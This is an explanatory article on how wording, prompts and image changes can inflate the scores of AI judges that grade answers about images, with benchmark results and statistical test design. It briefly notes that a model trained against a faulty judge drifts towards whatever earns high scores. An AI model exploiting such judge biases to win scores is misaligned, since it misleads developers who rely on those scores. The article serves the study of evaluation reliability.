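# Framing effects on AI judges of multimodal answers: when scores rise and correctness does not

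## How a model grades an answer about an image

A vision-language model, or multimodal model, takes images and text as input and produces text. It answers questions about photographs or charts in whole sentences, and its developers increasingly use another AI model, the judge, to score those answers. The score is useful only to the extent that it tracks the quality the developers want to measure. A framing effect makes the score less useful because a change in an answer's wording or presentation changes its score, even though the facts and the correctness of the answer stay the same.

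### Why models do the grading

The simplest way to grade by machine is to store the correct answer and check for a match, but this suits little besides multiple-choice questions. Suppose a photograph shows four bicycles leaning against a wall, and a model is asked how many there are. A program with the stored answer "4" correctly rejects "There are five bicycles," but it also rejects "There are four." A looser measure that counts shared words would give a high score to the wrong answer "There are five bicycles by the wall," because it differs from the correct sentence in only one word out of seven. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that exact matches and embedding distances (numerical measures of how alike two texts are) miss the rich context of a free-form answer.

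People can read such answers properly, but they are slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues needed 58 graders, most of them graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 text questions. A judge model can grade the same set again for every new version of a system, and it writes out reasons for its grades.

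According to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), the scores are used for benchmarking (ranking models on a standard set of questions), for choices during development, and for training, where the judge's verdict acts as a reward. A faulty judge can do lasting damage in training, because the trained model moves towards whatever earns a high score. *LLaVA-Critic* (2024) describes a purpose-built judge. Its developers used the judge's preferences to train another model, LLaVA-OneVision, by DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers). The trained model's answers became more structured, more detailed and better fitted to users' needs. Users may well want that, but a structured, detailed answer can still be wrong about the picture, and a judge that rewards structure and detail too heavily will train a model to supply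 them.

### From text judges to judges that see

Model grading began with text. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists of 80 two-turn questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding, with GPT-4 as the main judge. On votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when it compared first-turn answers in pairs, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. People often cite those figures to justify the whole method. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, so GPT-4 still agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was lower than the commonly cited 81%.

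Early AI judges of answers about images did not see the images. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) gave GPT-4 captions and bounding boxes (the coordinates of objects) instead of the picture. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) had a text-only GPT-4 score answers to the 60 questions in LLaVA-Bench, using hand-written descriptions of the benchmark's 24 images. Such a judge can check an answer only against what the description mentions. If the description mentions only "several bicycles", the judge cannot tell whether four or five is the right count.

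Chen and colleagues built the first benchmark for judges that receive the image. They collected 4,414 pairs of images and instructions from 14 datasets, had several models answer them, and compared the verdicts of eleven judges with annotations by six of the paper's authors. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores of GPT-4V, the strongest judge, had a correlation of 0.490 with human scores. It matched the human choice between two answers 63.6% of the time, or 77.3% with ties left out. The 77.3% figure is the closest comparison to the 85% for text, although the tasks and graders differ. Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.304, mainly because it gave nearly every answer about a 4, according to Chen and colleagues. Far stronger models have since replaced all of these judges, so the results are a starting point and weak evidence about a judge in 2026.

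### One grading call

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, write the basic operation as a function:

f(Q, I, R) → y, where y is a whole number from 1 to S.

Q is the question, I is the image, R is the answer being graded, and S is the top of the scale, which is 10 in their experiments. The formula does not show the grading instructions. Khan and colleagues list them as a separate input and add a written justification to the output. With P for the instructions and J for the justification, the full call is f(P, Q, I, R) → (y, J).

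A program fills in a template to produce the judge's prompt. The scoring template that Chen and colleagues used first describes the judge as a helpful assistant skilled at visual reasoning. It then instructs the judge to examine the image attentively and assess one response without bias, considering relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and granularity (fineness of detail), and not to let length influence the result. The template then describes each score from "Poor" to "Excellent" and gives the question and the answer, each between marked start and end lines. The stronger judges wrote an analysis first, then a score in a fixed format that a program could extract. When GPT-4V broke the format, the researchers sampled a new reply, and if that also failed, they dropped the item.

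In one worked case, the image shows a small red and black toy train in a park, and the question is who the train was built for. The answer was that it was built for children to play with, followed by some description of the scene. Gemini gave this answer 5. GPT-4V gave it 4, after checking the train's colour and surroundings against the picture and crediting the answer with "a minor display of creativity", which the grading instructions called for but the question did not.

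Repeating the same call can also give a different score, because judges usually generate their text with some randomness. Chen and colleagues repeated their gradings six times and counted a case as consistent when more than half of the six results were identical. GPT-4V met that modest standard in 61.1% of scoring cases and Gemini in 5.4%. A one-point difference between two wordings of an answer may therefore come from this randomness rather than from the wording. Khan and colleagues also found cases, mostly when judges scored answers singly, where the justification identified an error but the score did not reflect it. In the bicycle example, a judge might write that the photograph shows four bicycles and still give "five" the same score it would have given without noticing the error.

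### Three grading formats

Zheng and colleagues set out three ways of using a judge, and work on images took them over.

- In **single-answer scoring** the judge gives one answer a number. "There are five bicycles" might get a 3 out of 10.
- In **pairwise comparison** the judge gets two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. "There are four bicycles" should beat "There are five bicycles" however the two are worded.
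- In **reference-guided grading** the judge also gets a reference answer, an answer that the grader treats as correct. With "four" in front of it, the judge needs only to notice that "five" is different.

Scoring each answer on its own takes only one call per answer, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison takes many more calls as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs for every question.

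References help most where the judge would otherwise accept a wrong answer. In a small text-only test by Zheng and colleagues on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. GPT-4 had written the reference solutions itself beforehand, so it was able to solve the problems but was misled by the answers it was grading. For images, a reference can replace the picture. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the judge it does not need the visual information and supplies the question, the answer and one or more correct answers. The prompt also sets a score of 2 to 3 out of 5 for answers that are relevant but contain mistakes, so a judge following it would give the wrong bicycle count a middling score.

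Whether a judge scores answers singly or compares them in pairs affects what it notices. Khan and colleagues planted errors in good answers about images and also collected harmless changes, such as paraphrases. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 32.3% of the errors when it scored answers singly and 13.1% when it compared the damaged answer with the original. Single scoring did better on the harmless changes, with scores staying the same in 43.4% of cases, while the pairwise verdict was unaffected in only 14.6%. The measures differ somewhat between formats, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. Still, asking a judge to pick a winner seems to make it better at finding real differences but also more likely to react to harmless changes, which is the greater concern for framing.

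Three biases appear in nearly all of this literature. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt, such as coming first. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Self-preference bias is a judge's preference for answers it wrote itself.

### Correctness and overall quality

A judge's score usually measures several qualities at once, not just correctness, which makes framing effects harder to test for. The standard single-answer prompt from Zheng and colleagues asks the judge to consider six qualities (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and return one rating from 1 to 10, without stating how much weight accuracy gets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they merged these dimensions and suggest separating them. In the rubric of Chen and colleagues, a 5 requires an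 insightful, detailed and thorough answer, so, read literally, it denies full marks to a correct one-line answer. The same prompt tells the judge not to be influenced by length, which conflicts somewhat with rewarding detail, because detailed answers need more words.

According to *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a judge needs the image to check accuracy but can assess helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail from the text alone. A judge that does not use the image can therefore still follow most of its instructions, and its scores may look sensible as long as the fuller answer also happens to be correct.

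Some reward for fuller answers is therefore legitimate, because the instructions call for it. In another worked case from Chen and colleagues, all four answers correctly gave 2014 as the year at the top of a magazine. Gemini ranked the bare answer last, which is defensible under a rubric that values explanation. An answer that quoted the printed dates as running to 1 June came second in its ranking. GPT-4V ranked that answer last, below the bare one, on the ground that the cover read 10 June. If GPT-4V read the cover correctly, Gemini had rewarded a false detail.

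Score inflation is a rise in the judge's score with no rise in correctness. If the instructions cover only accuracy, any such rise is a fault. If they also cover depth and detail, the part of the rise due to true, relevant detail is not inflation. Suppose the wrong answer about the bicycles becomes "There are five bicycles, leaning against a brick wall", and the wall is brick. One could argue for a small rise under the mixed instructions, but it would mislead anyone who reads the score as a measure of accuracy. If the answer becomes "A careful look at the photograph confirms that there are clearly five bicycles", it adds only assurance, so a higher score is inflation under either set of instructions. If the answer adds an invented detail, such as a red bicycle with a basket, the score should fall.

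The park-bench example in Zou and colleagues is of this last kind. The question is what a park is called, and the photograph does not show the name. One answer makes no claim about the name, while the other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human graders chose the first answer and the judge chose the second, even though, when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the name could not be determined. Zou and colleagues call this tendency to favour the fuller answer informativeness bias.

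A rise in the accuracy score is much easier to interpret when the judge scores accuracy separately from other qualities. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* had GPT-4 grade accuracy and relevancy separately, each from 0 to 10. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) has the judge grade accuracy and detailedness, and instructs it not to give credit for detail to hallucinated parts, meaning content that contradicts the image. An answer's style could still affect the accuracy score, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

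### Four places where framing can enter

The grading call has four inputs, and each can introduce framing. In the bicycle example, the photograph shows four bicycles and the answer gives five, so a tester must change the presentation without changing either count.

An edit to the answer can change its framing without changing its claim. For example, "There are five bicycles" can become "There are clearly five bicycles," which is equally wrong. Changes of tone or layout are the clearest cases, because a judge may legitimately give credit for the detail in added description.

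The question can be reworded, for example from "How many bicycles are there?" to "Count the bicycles in the photograph." Lee and colleagues make a larger change by appending a detailed caption of the image to the question. A caption about the wall and the weather adds nothing that isn't already visible in the image, but one that mentions four bicycles works more like a reference answer. If the judge then gave "five" a lower score, it would be hard to call that a worse judgment.

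The tester can vary the grading instructions without changing the task, for example by listing the same criteria in a different order or relabeling the lowest score from "poor" to "weak". Adding creativity to the criteria would give the judge a new task, so a different score would be appropriate.

The tester can alter the image by brightening the photograph slightly or printing the word "bicycles" in an empty corner. Lee and colleagues use both visual transformations that preserve the content and overlays of words from the question. These alterations also need care, because cropping out one bicycle or covering it with a caption changes the correct count to three.

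All of these are neutral changes, after which a sound judge should give the same score. A breaking change removes or contradicts the evidence. If the tester replaces the photograph with a black rectangle, even the correct answer, "four", should lose marks because nothing supports it. Lee and colleagues measure steadiness under neutral changes with Bias-Conformity (BC) and the drop in scores after breaking changes with Bias-Deviation (BD). Both measures are necessary because a judge that gave every answer a score of 4 would be perfectly steady under any framing but would not lower its score when the evidence was gone.

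## How to test whether framing moves a score

In the basic test, a tester sends the judge a question, image and answer (Q, I, R) and records the score y, then changes one of the three, sends the new version and records its score ŷ. The judge model and its settings stay the same, as do the grading instructions unless the tester wants to vary them. After a neutral change, the two scores should match. If they differ in the same direction over many pairs, by more than regrading the unchanged version would produce, the change has moved the score.

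Pairing matters because scores differ between answers by much more than framing is likely to change them. If a tester compared 200 plainly worded answers with 200 confident answers to other questions, a gap between the average scores could arise because one set of questions was easier. A paired test avoids this by comparing different framings of the same answer.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, used this design on text-only judges. They had a language model rewrite answers or add a sentence to the judge's prompt, for example by inserting an invented book citation, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. The change had to leave the answer's correctness alone and be large enough for a bias to show.

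A judge that gives every answer an 8 would pass every neutral test, so the tester also needs breaking changes, which should lower the score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score proposals for machine learning research, a text-only task. Mistral-Small 3.2 came close to this kind of judge, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though it wrote a different justification for each. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones, but this difference had almost no effect on its scores.

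### How Lee and colleagues built MM-JudgeBias

Lee and colleagues' MM-JudgeBias, published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, turns the paired test into a benchmark for judges that see images. Its images come from 29 existing benchmarks and include photographs, charts, tables, app screens, medical scans and exam problems. Many of the original questions were too easy or allowed a judge to ignore one of its inputs, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new questions for each image and ranked them. Twelve people then chose the best of the three and rejected it if it conflicted with the image, did not need the image, strayed from the subject area or had no answer. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each wrote about a third of the answers, so that the judges would score answers of varying quality.

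The result was 1,804 samples, with about 200 for each of nine changes.

| Change | What the judge receives | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed | A black image | Lower |
| Question removed | An empty question | Lower |
| Both removed | A black image and an empty question | Lower |
| Question swapped | An unrelated question | Lower |
| Image swapped | An unrelated image | Lower |
| Caption added | The question plus a detailed description of the image | Same |
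| Image added | A text-only task plus an unrelated image | Same |
| Image altered | The image after changes of orientation, colour or sharpness | Same |
| Words added to the image | The image with the question or a keyword printed on it | Same |

All nine changes alter the question or the image and leave the answer unchanged, so the main benchmark cannot show whether rewording an answer raises its score. Lee and colleagues did test padded answers in a smaller side experiment. They used 26 models as judges, four of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran everything three times. Each judge wrote feedback before giving its score.

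### Checking that a neutral change is neutral

Automatic editing can change the correct answer in a pair labeled "neutral". Lee and colleagues' program alters an image by applying one randomly chosen geometric operation, from a list that includes mirroring and turning the image upside down, and seven to nine adjustments such as brightness or film grain. Mirroring changes which bicycle is on the left, though not how many bicycles there are. The published example of this kind of edit shows a figure on a grid, with the bottom-left dot as the origin, and the question begins by asking for the vertex with the largest x-coordinate. Mirroring that figure could change the correct answer.

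In the published example for added captions, the image is a table of singers and their vocal ranges, but the caption describes a bald man in a café with a plate of poached eggs. A lower score there might be a reasonable response to a confusing question. The mismatch could be a mistake in one illustration rather than a fault in the data, but finding out requires reading the pairs.

Lee and colleagues had people check all 197 pairs in which an unrelated image accompanies a text-only task, and the reviewers agreed with the automatic filter every time. People should check the other neutral changes too. Reviewers should see both versions without the judge's scores and say whether the answer is equally correct in each, and whether the grading instructions would justify different scores. Before anyone looks at the results, researchers should exclude pairs that fail either test.

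When a change adds material to the prompt, a further control is to add material with no relevant content, because an added sentence might move the score through what it says or simply by making the prompt longer. Zhang and Yang gave their text-only judges packets of either relevant or irrelevant facts about each proposal. For one pair of models, the irrelevant packets affected the results at least as strongly as the relevant ones, so Zhang and Yang attributed the small effect to the format. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on their text-only tasks, adding a blank image instead of an unrelated one. GPT-5 mini was almost equally steady with either image (BC of 0.948 for both), so the content of the unrelated image can explain little of its effect. The gap was larger for the purpose-built judge LLaVA-Critic-7B, with a BC of 0.971 for the blank image and 0.953 for the unrelated one.

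### BD, BC and the signed shift

Bias-Deviation, the measure for breaking changes, takes the fall in the score as a share of the largest possible fall:

BD = mean of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over samples with y above 1.

Suppose an answer gets 8 with its image and 3 with a black rectangle in its place. The score fell by 5 points out of a possible 7, so the pair contributes 0.71. A rise counts as zero. Answers that start at 1 are excluded because their scores can't fall.

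Bias-Conformity, the measure for neutral changes, takes the size of the move as a share of the largest possible move in either direction and subtracts it from 1:

BC = mean of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y).

If y = 6, ŷ = 8 and S, the top of the scale, is 10, the score could fall from 6 by at most 5 or rise by at most 4. The denominator is the larger of these, so BC = 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The judge that always gives a score of 8 gets a perfect BC of 1 and a BD of 0. Lee and colleagues reported how much each judge's scores varied between samples so that readers could spot a constant scorer. LLaVA-Critic-72B has a milder form of this problem. Its BC averaged about 0.94 over the four neutral changes, the highest of any judge, but its BD was only 0.15 when the image was missing. Its scores also varied less between samples than those of almost every other judge. The benchmark also reports an overall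 average of BD and BC, which partly hides this pattern.

BC values tend to look more reassuring than they are. The largest possible move from a starting score of 8 is 7 points, so a judge that moved such scores by 0.7 points on average would still have a BC of 0.9. A difference of 0.7 points would be large on many leaderboards.

BC also doesn't measure the direction of a score change. If the score in the worked example had fallen from 6 to 4 instead of rising to 8, BC would still be 0.6, though only the rise could be inflation. A study of inflation therefore also needs the signed shift, the mean of ŷ − y, which is +2 for the rise and −2 for the fall. The signed shift can't replace BC, because increases and decreases can cancel out. If framing raised half the scores by 2 points and lowered the other half by 2, the signed shift would be zero even though the judge was sensitive to framing.

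### Repeat noise

Suppose a judge gives every answer in a set a 6, then regrades them with nothing changed and gives half of them 5 and the other half 7. BC is 0.8 even though there was no framing. BD is 0.1 even though no evidence was missing, because it counts only drops in score. Only the signed shift is correctly zero.

Repeat noise may account for a good part of the apparent sensitivity to neutral changes in MM-JudgeBias. The variance between runs averaged 0.8 across the judges. If that is the variance of a single score, in squared points, and the noise is roughly bell-shaped, two gradings of an identical input would differ by about one point on average. For an answer that scores 8, that difference alone would lower BC to about 0.86, and the average BC for the four neutral changes ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. The LLaVA-Critic judges are an exception. Their variance between runs was 0.0,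 so nearly all of their lost BC must come from the changes.

Testing whether framing moves a score requires a baseline, which comes from grading the unchanged input again. In Ye and colleagues' text-only study, GPT-4 Turbo kept its verdict in 85.8% of cases when told which models had written the answers, almost the same as the 85.6% when nothing changed. Without the baseline, the one verdict in seven that changed could be mistaken for an effect of revealing the models. Swapping the positions of the two answers did affect ChatGPT, which kept its verdict in 56.6% of cases after the swap and in 90.6% when nothing changed.

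An AI judge's single verdicts vary more between identical runs than its average scores do. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 text prompts. Repeating the run unchanged moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average.

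The same distinction probably explains why reports on repeat noise seem to disagree. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for multimodal models, reports very small standard deviations in mean scores when its judge graded identical outputs three times. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) instead looks at single scores for attempts to turn tables into structured text. Three gradings of the same output agreed exactly in 68.6% of 312 cases. The typical gap between the highest and lowest score was zero, but the largest was 25 points. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two text judges graded each answer 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise within the same question. The paper concludes that the difference between a single 8 and a single 9 is not reliable evidence about quality. A tester who wants to publish one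 striking example of framing should regrade it many times first.

Setting the judge's temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words) to zero reduces the noise, sometimes a lot. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, the temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. But Yorke's judge still gave varying scores at temperature zero on a fixed model version. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier numbers, because doing so can distort the quantity under study. Suppose a judge gives an answer 7 in 55% of gradings and 8 in 45%, and a framing reverses those shares. The framing raises the average score by only 0.1 points, but at temperature zero the judge would probably give 7 before and 8 after. A framing that moved the shares from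 80–20 to 60–40 would probably seem to have no effect. Testers should use the temperature at which the judge will run in practice.

Each framing needs its own reruns, because a change in wording can also make a judge more or less consistent. In Yorke's experiment with eight versions of the grading instructions, between 2.0% and 21.2% of outcomes changed when the same version was rerun. To compare two versions, Yorke therefore takes the share of outcomes that differ between them and subtracts the average of their rerun rates. When the instructions put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default. The two rerun rates were 21.2% and 19.3%, so the excess was only 6.7 percentage points.

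Averaging several gradings of each input reduces random noise, but a framing effect remains because it pushes each grading in the same direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* similarly found that when judges were consistently too harsh or too lenient, repetition made the wrong score more precise. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes from repeated runs of one small text-only judge. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the votes mostly shared the same errors.

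### Separating a changed answer from changed grading

The answering model and the judge usually both read the framed question, so scores could rise because the answers changed or because the judge graded them differently. A two-by-two design separates these effects. The answering model writes one set of answers to the neutral question and another to the framed question, and the judge grades both sets twice, once with each question.

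The numbers below are invented. The neutral question might be "How many bicycles are there?" and the framed one might be "As an expert observer will easily confirm, how many bicycles are there?" People have checked every answer against the photographs and found that 60% are correct in each set.

| Mean score out of 10 (invented) | Graded with the neutral question | Graded with the framed question |
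|---|---|---|
| Answers written to the neutral question | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Answers written to the framed question | 6.5 | 7.6 |

A study that compared only the first and last cells would report a rise of 1.6 points. Here is how it splits:

- The grading effect is 6.8 − 6.0 = 0.8. These are the same answers, word for word, so the rise comes from the judge.
- The answering effect is 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5. The judge saw the neutral question both times, so the rise comes from the way the answers changed.
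- The interaction is 7.6 − 6.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It is what remains when the two effects don't simply add up. Here the framed question raises the answers written for it by 1.1 points and the other answers by only 0.8.

The grading effect is the clearest case of inflation because the answers did not change. The 0.5 points are harder to classify because they could reflect either useful detail or mere assurance, and someone has to read the answers to find out.

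The two sets can have equal accuracy even if they get different questions right. If 60 of 100 answers are correct without the framing, the framed version might turn ten wrong answers into right ones and ten right answers into wrong ones, and accuracy would still be 60%. The tester therefore needs a correctness label for every answer, and should look separately at the questions where correctness stayed the same.

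Some researchers instead average the grading effect over both sets of answers, which gives 0.95, and the answering effect over both gradings, which gives 0.65. These also add up to 1.6, with the interaction shared equally between them. Either version is fine if the report states which it uses. Yorke extended the design to three factors (the criteria, the output format and the task description) but kept the answers fixed, so all the differences came from the grading.

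### Right and wrong answers

An average rise of 0.8 points can come from very different changes in the scores of correct and wrong answers. In the invented example, 60% of the answers are correct. Suppose that under the neutral question the correct answers average 7.2 and the wrong ones 4.2, for an overall mean of 6.0. Under the framed question, the correct answers might rise to 7.4 and the wrong ones to 5.9. The overall mean is then 6.8, as in the table, but the gap between correct and wrong answers has shrunk from 3.0 points to 1.5, which halves the signal for anyone using the score to find errors. If both groups had risen by 0.8, the gap would still be 3.0 points.

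BD and BC do not account for correctness, so the tester has to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Correct answers often start near the top of the scale and have little room to rise, which by itself can make the effect on wrong answers look larger. It helps to report how many answers in each group already have the top score.

The tester must split the answers by human-verified correctness, not by the judge's first score. If the tester selects answers that scored low the first time, some will have scored low by chance and will tend to score higher on regrading, even if nothing has changed.

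### How many pairs a test needs

For each pair, the tester calculates the difference ŷ − y. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean difference, is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Miller recommends this paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two framings. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean difference.

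To plan a study, the tester chooses the smallest shift worth finding. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if a shift of that size exists, the study will detect it four times out of five. This requires the shift to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the usual significance threshold and another 0.84 to pass it in 80% of repetitions. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a target of 0.2 points,

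n = (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.2)² = 21² = 441 pairs.

Detecting a shift half as large, 0.1 points, takes four times as many pairs, or 1,764, while a shift of 0.5 points takes only about 71. MM-JudgeBias has about 200 samples for each change, which is enough to detect a shift of 0.3 points under the same assumption. An interaction needs more data than a simple effect of the same size because it combines four noisy scores. If the two grading differences vary independently, detecting an interaction of 0.2 points would take about 882 questions.

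Pairing greatly reduces the number of answers needed. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points in each condition, and the two scores for the same answer correlate at about 0.72, the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Without pairing, the same study would need about 1,570 answers in each condition.

Regrading can also reduce the number of pairs needed, though it takes more judge calls. Suppose repeat noise has a variance of 0.8 per score, so it accounts for 1.6 of the differences' total variance of 2.25 (1.5²). Averaging three gradings of every input cuts that 1.6 to about 0.53. The study then needs about 232 pairs instead of 441, but 1,392 judge calls instead of 882. Regrading is probably the better choice when people must check every answer by hand, and adding pairs when labelled answers are plentiful.

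These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 50 answers make 500 pairs, but they carry much less information than pairs from 500 separate questions. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension benchmark, with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for paraphrases by resampling whole questions. A program draws questions at random, with all their paraphrases, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies.

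For pairwise comparison, the corresponding test is McNemar's. It uses only the cases in which the verdict changed to check whether more changed in one direction than in the other. Yang and colleagues used it to compare text judges, and only two differences remained significant after a correction for running 18 tests. A study of 26 judges under four neutral changes would involve 104 tests. Without a correction, about five would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if framing had no effect.

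Missing replies can also bias a comparison. If a framing makes the judge refuse more often or break the output format, the scores with and without that framing cover different sets of answers. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues therefore used only the items for which both judges gave a readable verdict. But in their debate experiment, in which two judges argued over a verdict, the program counted an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for the first answer and did not record when it did so. They concluded that they could not tell how much of the change in accuracy came from the debate.

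### Claiming that framing has no effect

A small study will often find no significant shift simply because it is small. To claim that framing does not matter, the tester has to show that any effect is smaller than some margin. According to *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a paper on simulations of human behaviour, the researcher should set the margin in advance, based on how the result will be used. The usual method, two one-sided tests, supports a claim of equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

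Suppose the margin is 0.2 points either way and the observed mean shift is 0.05. With 441 pairs and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 90% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, which is within the margin, so the tester can claim equivalence. With 50 pairs it runs from −0.30 to 0.40. Neither result is significant, but the second is compatible with a shift twice as large as the margin. A study designed to show equivalence needs about 482 pairs here if the true shift is zero, slightly more than one designed to detect a shift as large as the margin.

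Choosing the margin is the hardest part, and there is no standard value for judge scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also gives results for margins of 5 and 7 so that readers can apply their own. For a leaderboard, a sensible margin would be smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models. If that gap is 0.1 points, showing that framing moves scores by less than 0.2 does not rule out a change in the ranking.

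### Model rankings

If framing raises every model's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. If model A averages 7.0 and model B 6.8, a uniform rise of 0.8 gives 7.8 and 7.6, and A still leads. But if B tends to write in a style that gains another 0.3 points from the framing, B finishes at 7.9 and overtakes A. An interaction between framing and answer style can therefore affect a leaderboard more than a larger uniform effect. A uniform rise still causes trouble where there is a pass mark. If the mark is 7, some answers that used to fail will now pass.

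A change in rank needs its own baseline, which is how much the rank varies between unchanged runs. In three unchanged runs of Yorke's default setup, the same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Its rank varied because several neighbouring models scored within about two points of it. If a framing had moved the model by four places, that change would have been no larger than the change between identical runs.

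Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which scores can change when a new version replaces an old judge, and the same distinction applies to framing. If all scores shift together, a correction can restore the old scale. If the ranking of answers changes, no correction of the old scores will recover the new order, and all the answers need grading again. If the scores bunch together on a few values, the judge no longer separates good answers from bad ones and should not be used. Any report should therefore give the spread of scores as well as the mean. When Zhang and Yang reworded the grading prompt for Mistral-Small 3.2 without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53, while the same rewording made no difference to the previous version.

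## Experiments that reword the answer

Adding "certainly" to a wrong answer, formatting it as a bulleted list or padding it to three times its length does not make it more correct. Most experiments with such changes use text-only judges. They show that wording can affect a judge's scores, but not how much it would affect the scores of a judge that can see the picture.

### Certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a text-only benchmark built around phrases such as "certainly" and "I'm not sure". The researchers took the 20 phrases of certainty and the 20 phrases of doubt that language models used most often and had GPT-4o work them into existing answers. People then smoothed out the wording. The five judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the results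 are weak evidence about any judge in use in 2026.

The larger part of EMBER has 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing chatbot, each in a plain, a certain and a doubtful version. The judge gets the question, a reference answer and one version, and decides only whether the answer is correct. This isolates the effect of wording unusually well, because the judge has the right answer and isn't asked about style. Human graders had marked 844 of GPT-4's answers correct and 156 wrong. The judges accepted the following shares of these answers as correct.

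| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, certain | Correct, doubtful | Wrong, plain | Wrong, certain | Wrong, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
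| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |

Hedging hurt the judges' accuracy most. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of the correct answers in plain wording but only 47.8% of the same answers with a hedge, while Llama-3-70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. The paper concludes that more capable judges are more robust. GPT-4o does not fit that conclusion very well, since it was one of the strongest models of its time and still lost 19 points.

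EMBER's own measure is the verdict switch rate, the share of answers whose verdict differs from the verdict on the plain version, in either direction. For Llama-3-8B on hedged correct answers, the rate was 47.4%, with 47.3% going from accepted to rejected and 0.1% going the other way. The rate includes verdicts that would have changed on a repeat run anyway, so a small value such as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.2% on the same answers may mean very little. But such noise would not move nearly all the changed verdicts in the same direction, as happened with Llama-3-8B.

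Hedging made Llama-3-8B stricter with wrong answers too, which raised its accuracy on them from 46.8% to 87.2%. The gap between the shares of correct and wrong answers it accepted narrowed from 42 points to 35, so it kept most of its modest ability to tell them apart. Hedging would therefore distort a leaderboard based on this judge mainly when some models hedge and others don't.

EMBER mainly found a penalty on hedging, and almost no evidence that a confident tone inflates scores. Its five judges and two answering systems allow ten comparisons between plain and confident wrong answers. Judges accepted more of the confident answers in three comparisons, by at most 1.3 points (two answers out of 153), and fewer in the other seven. This mild penalty on certainty may partly be a reaction to clumsy English, since one published example reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds."

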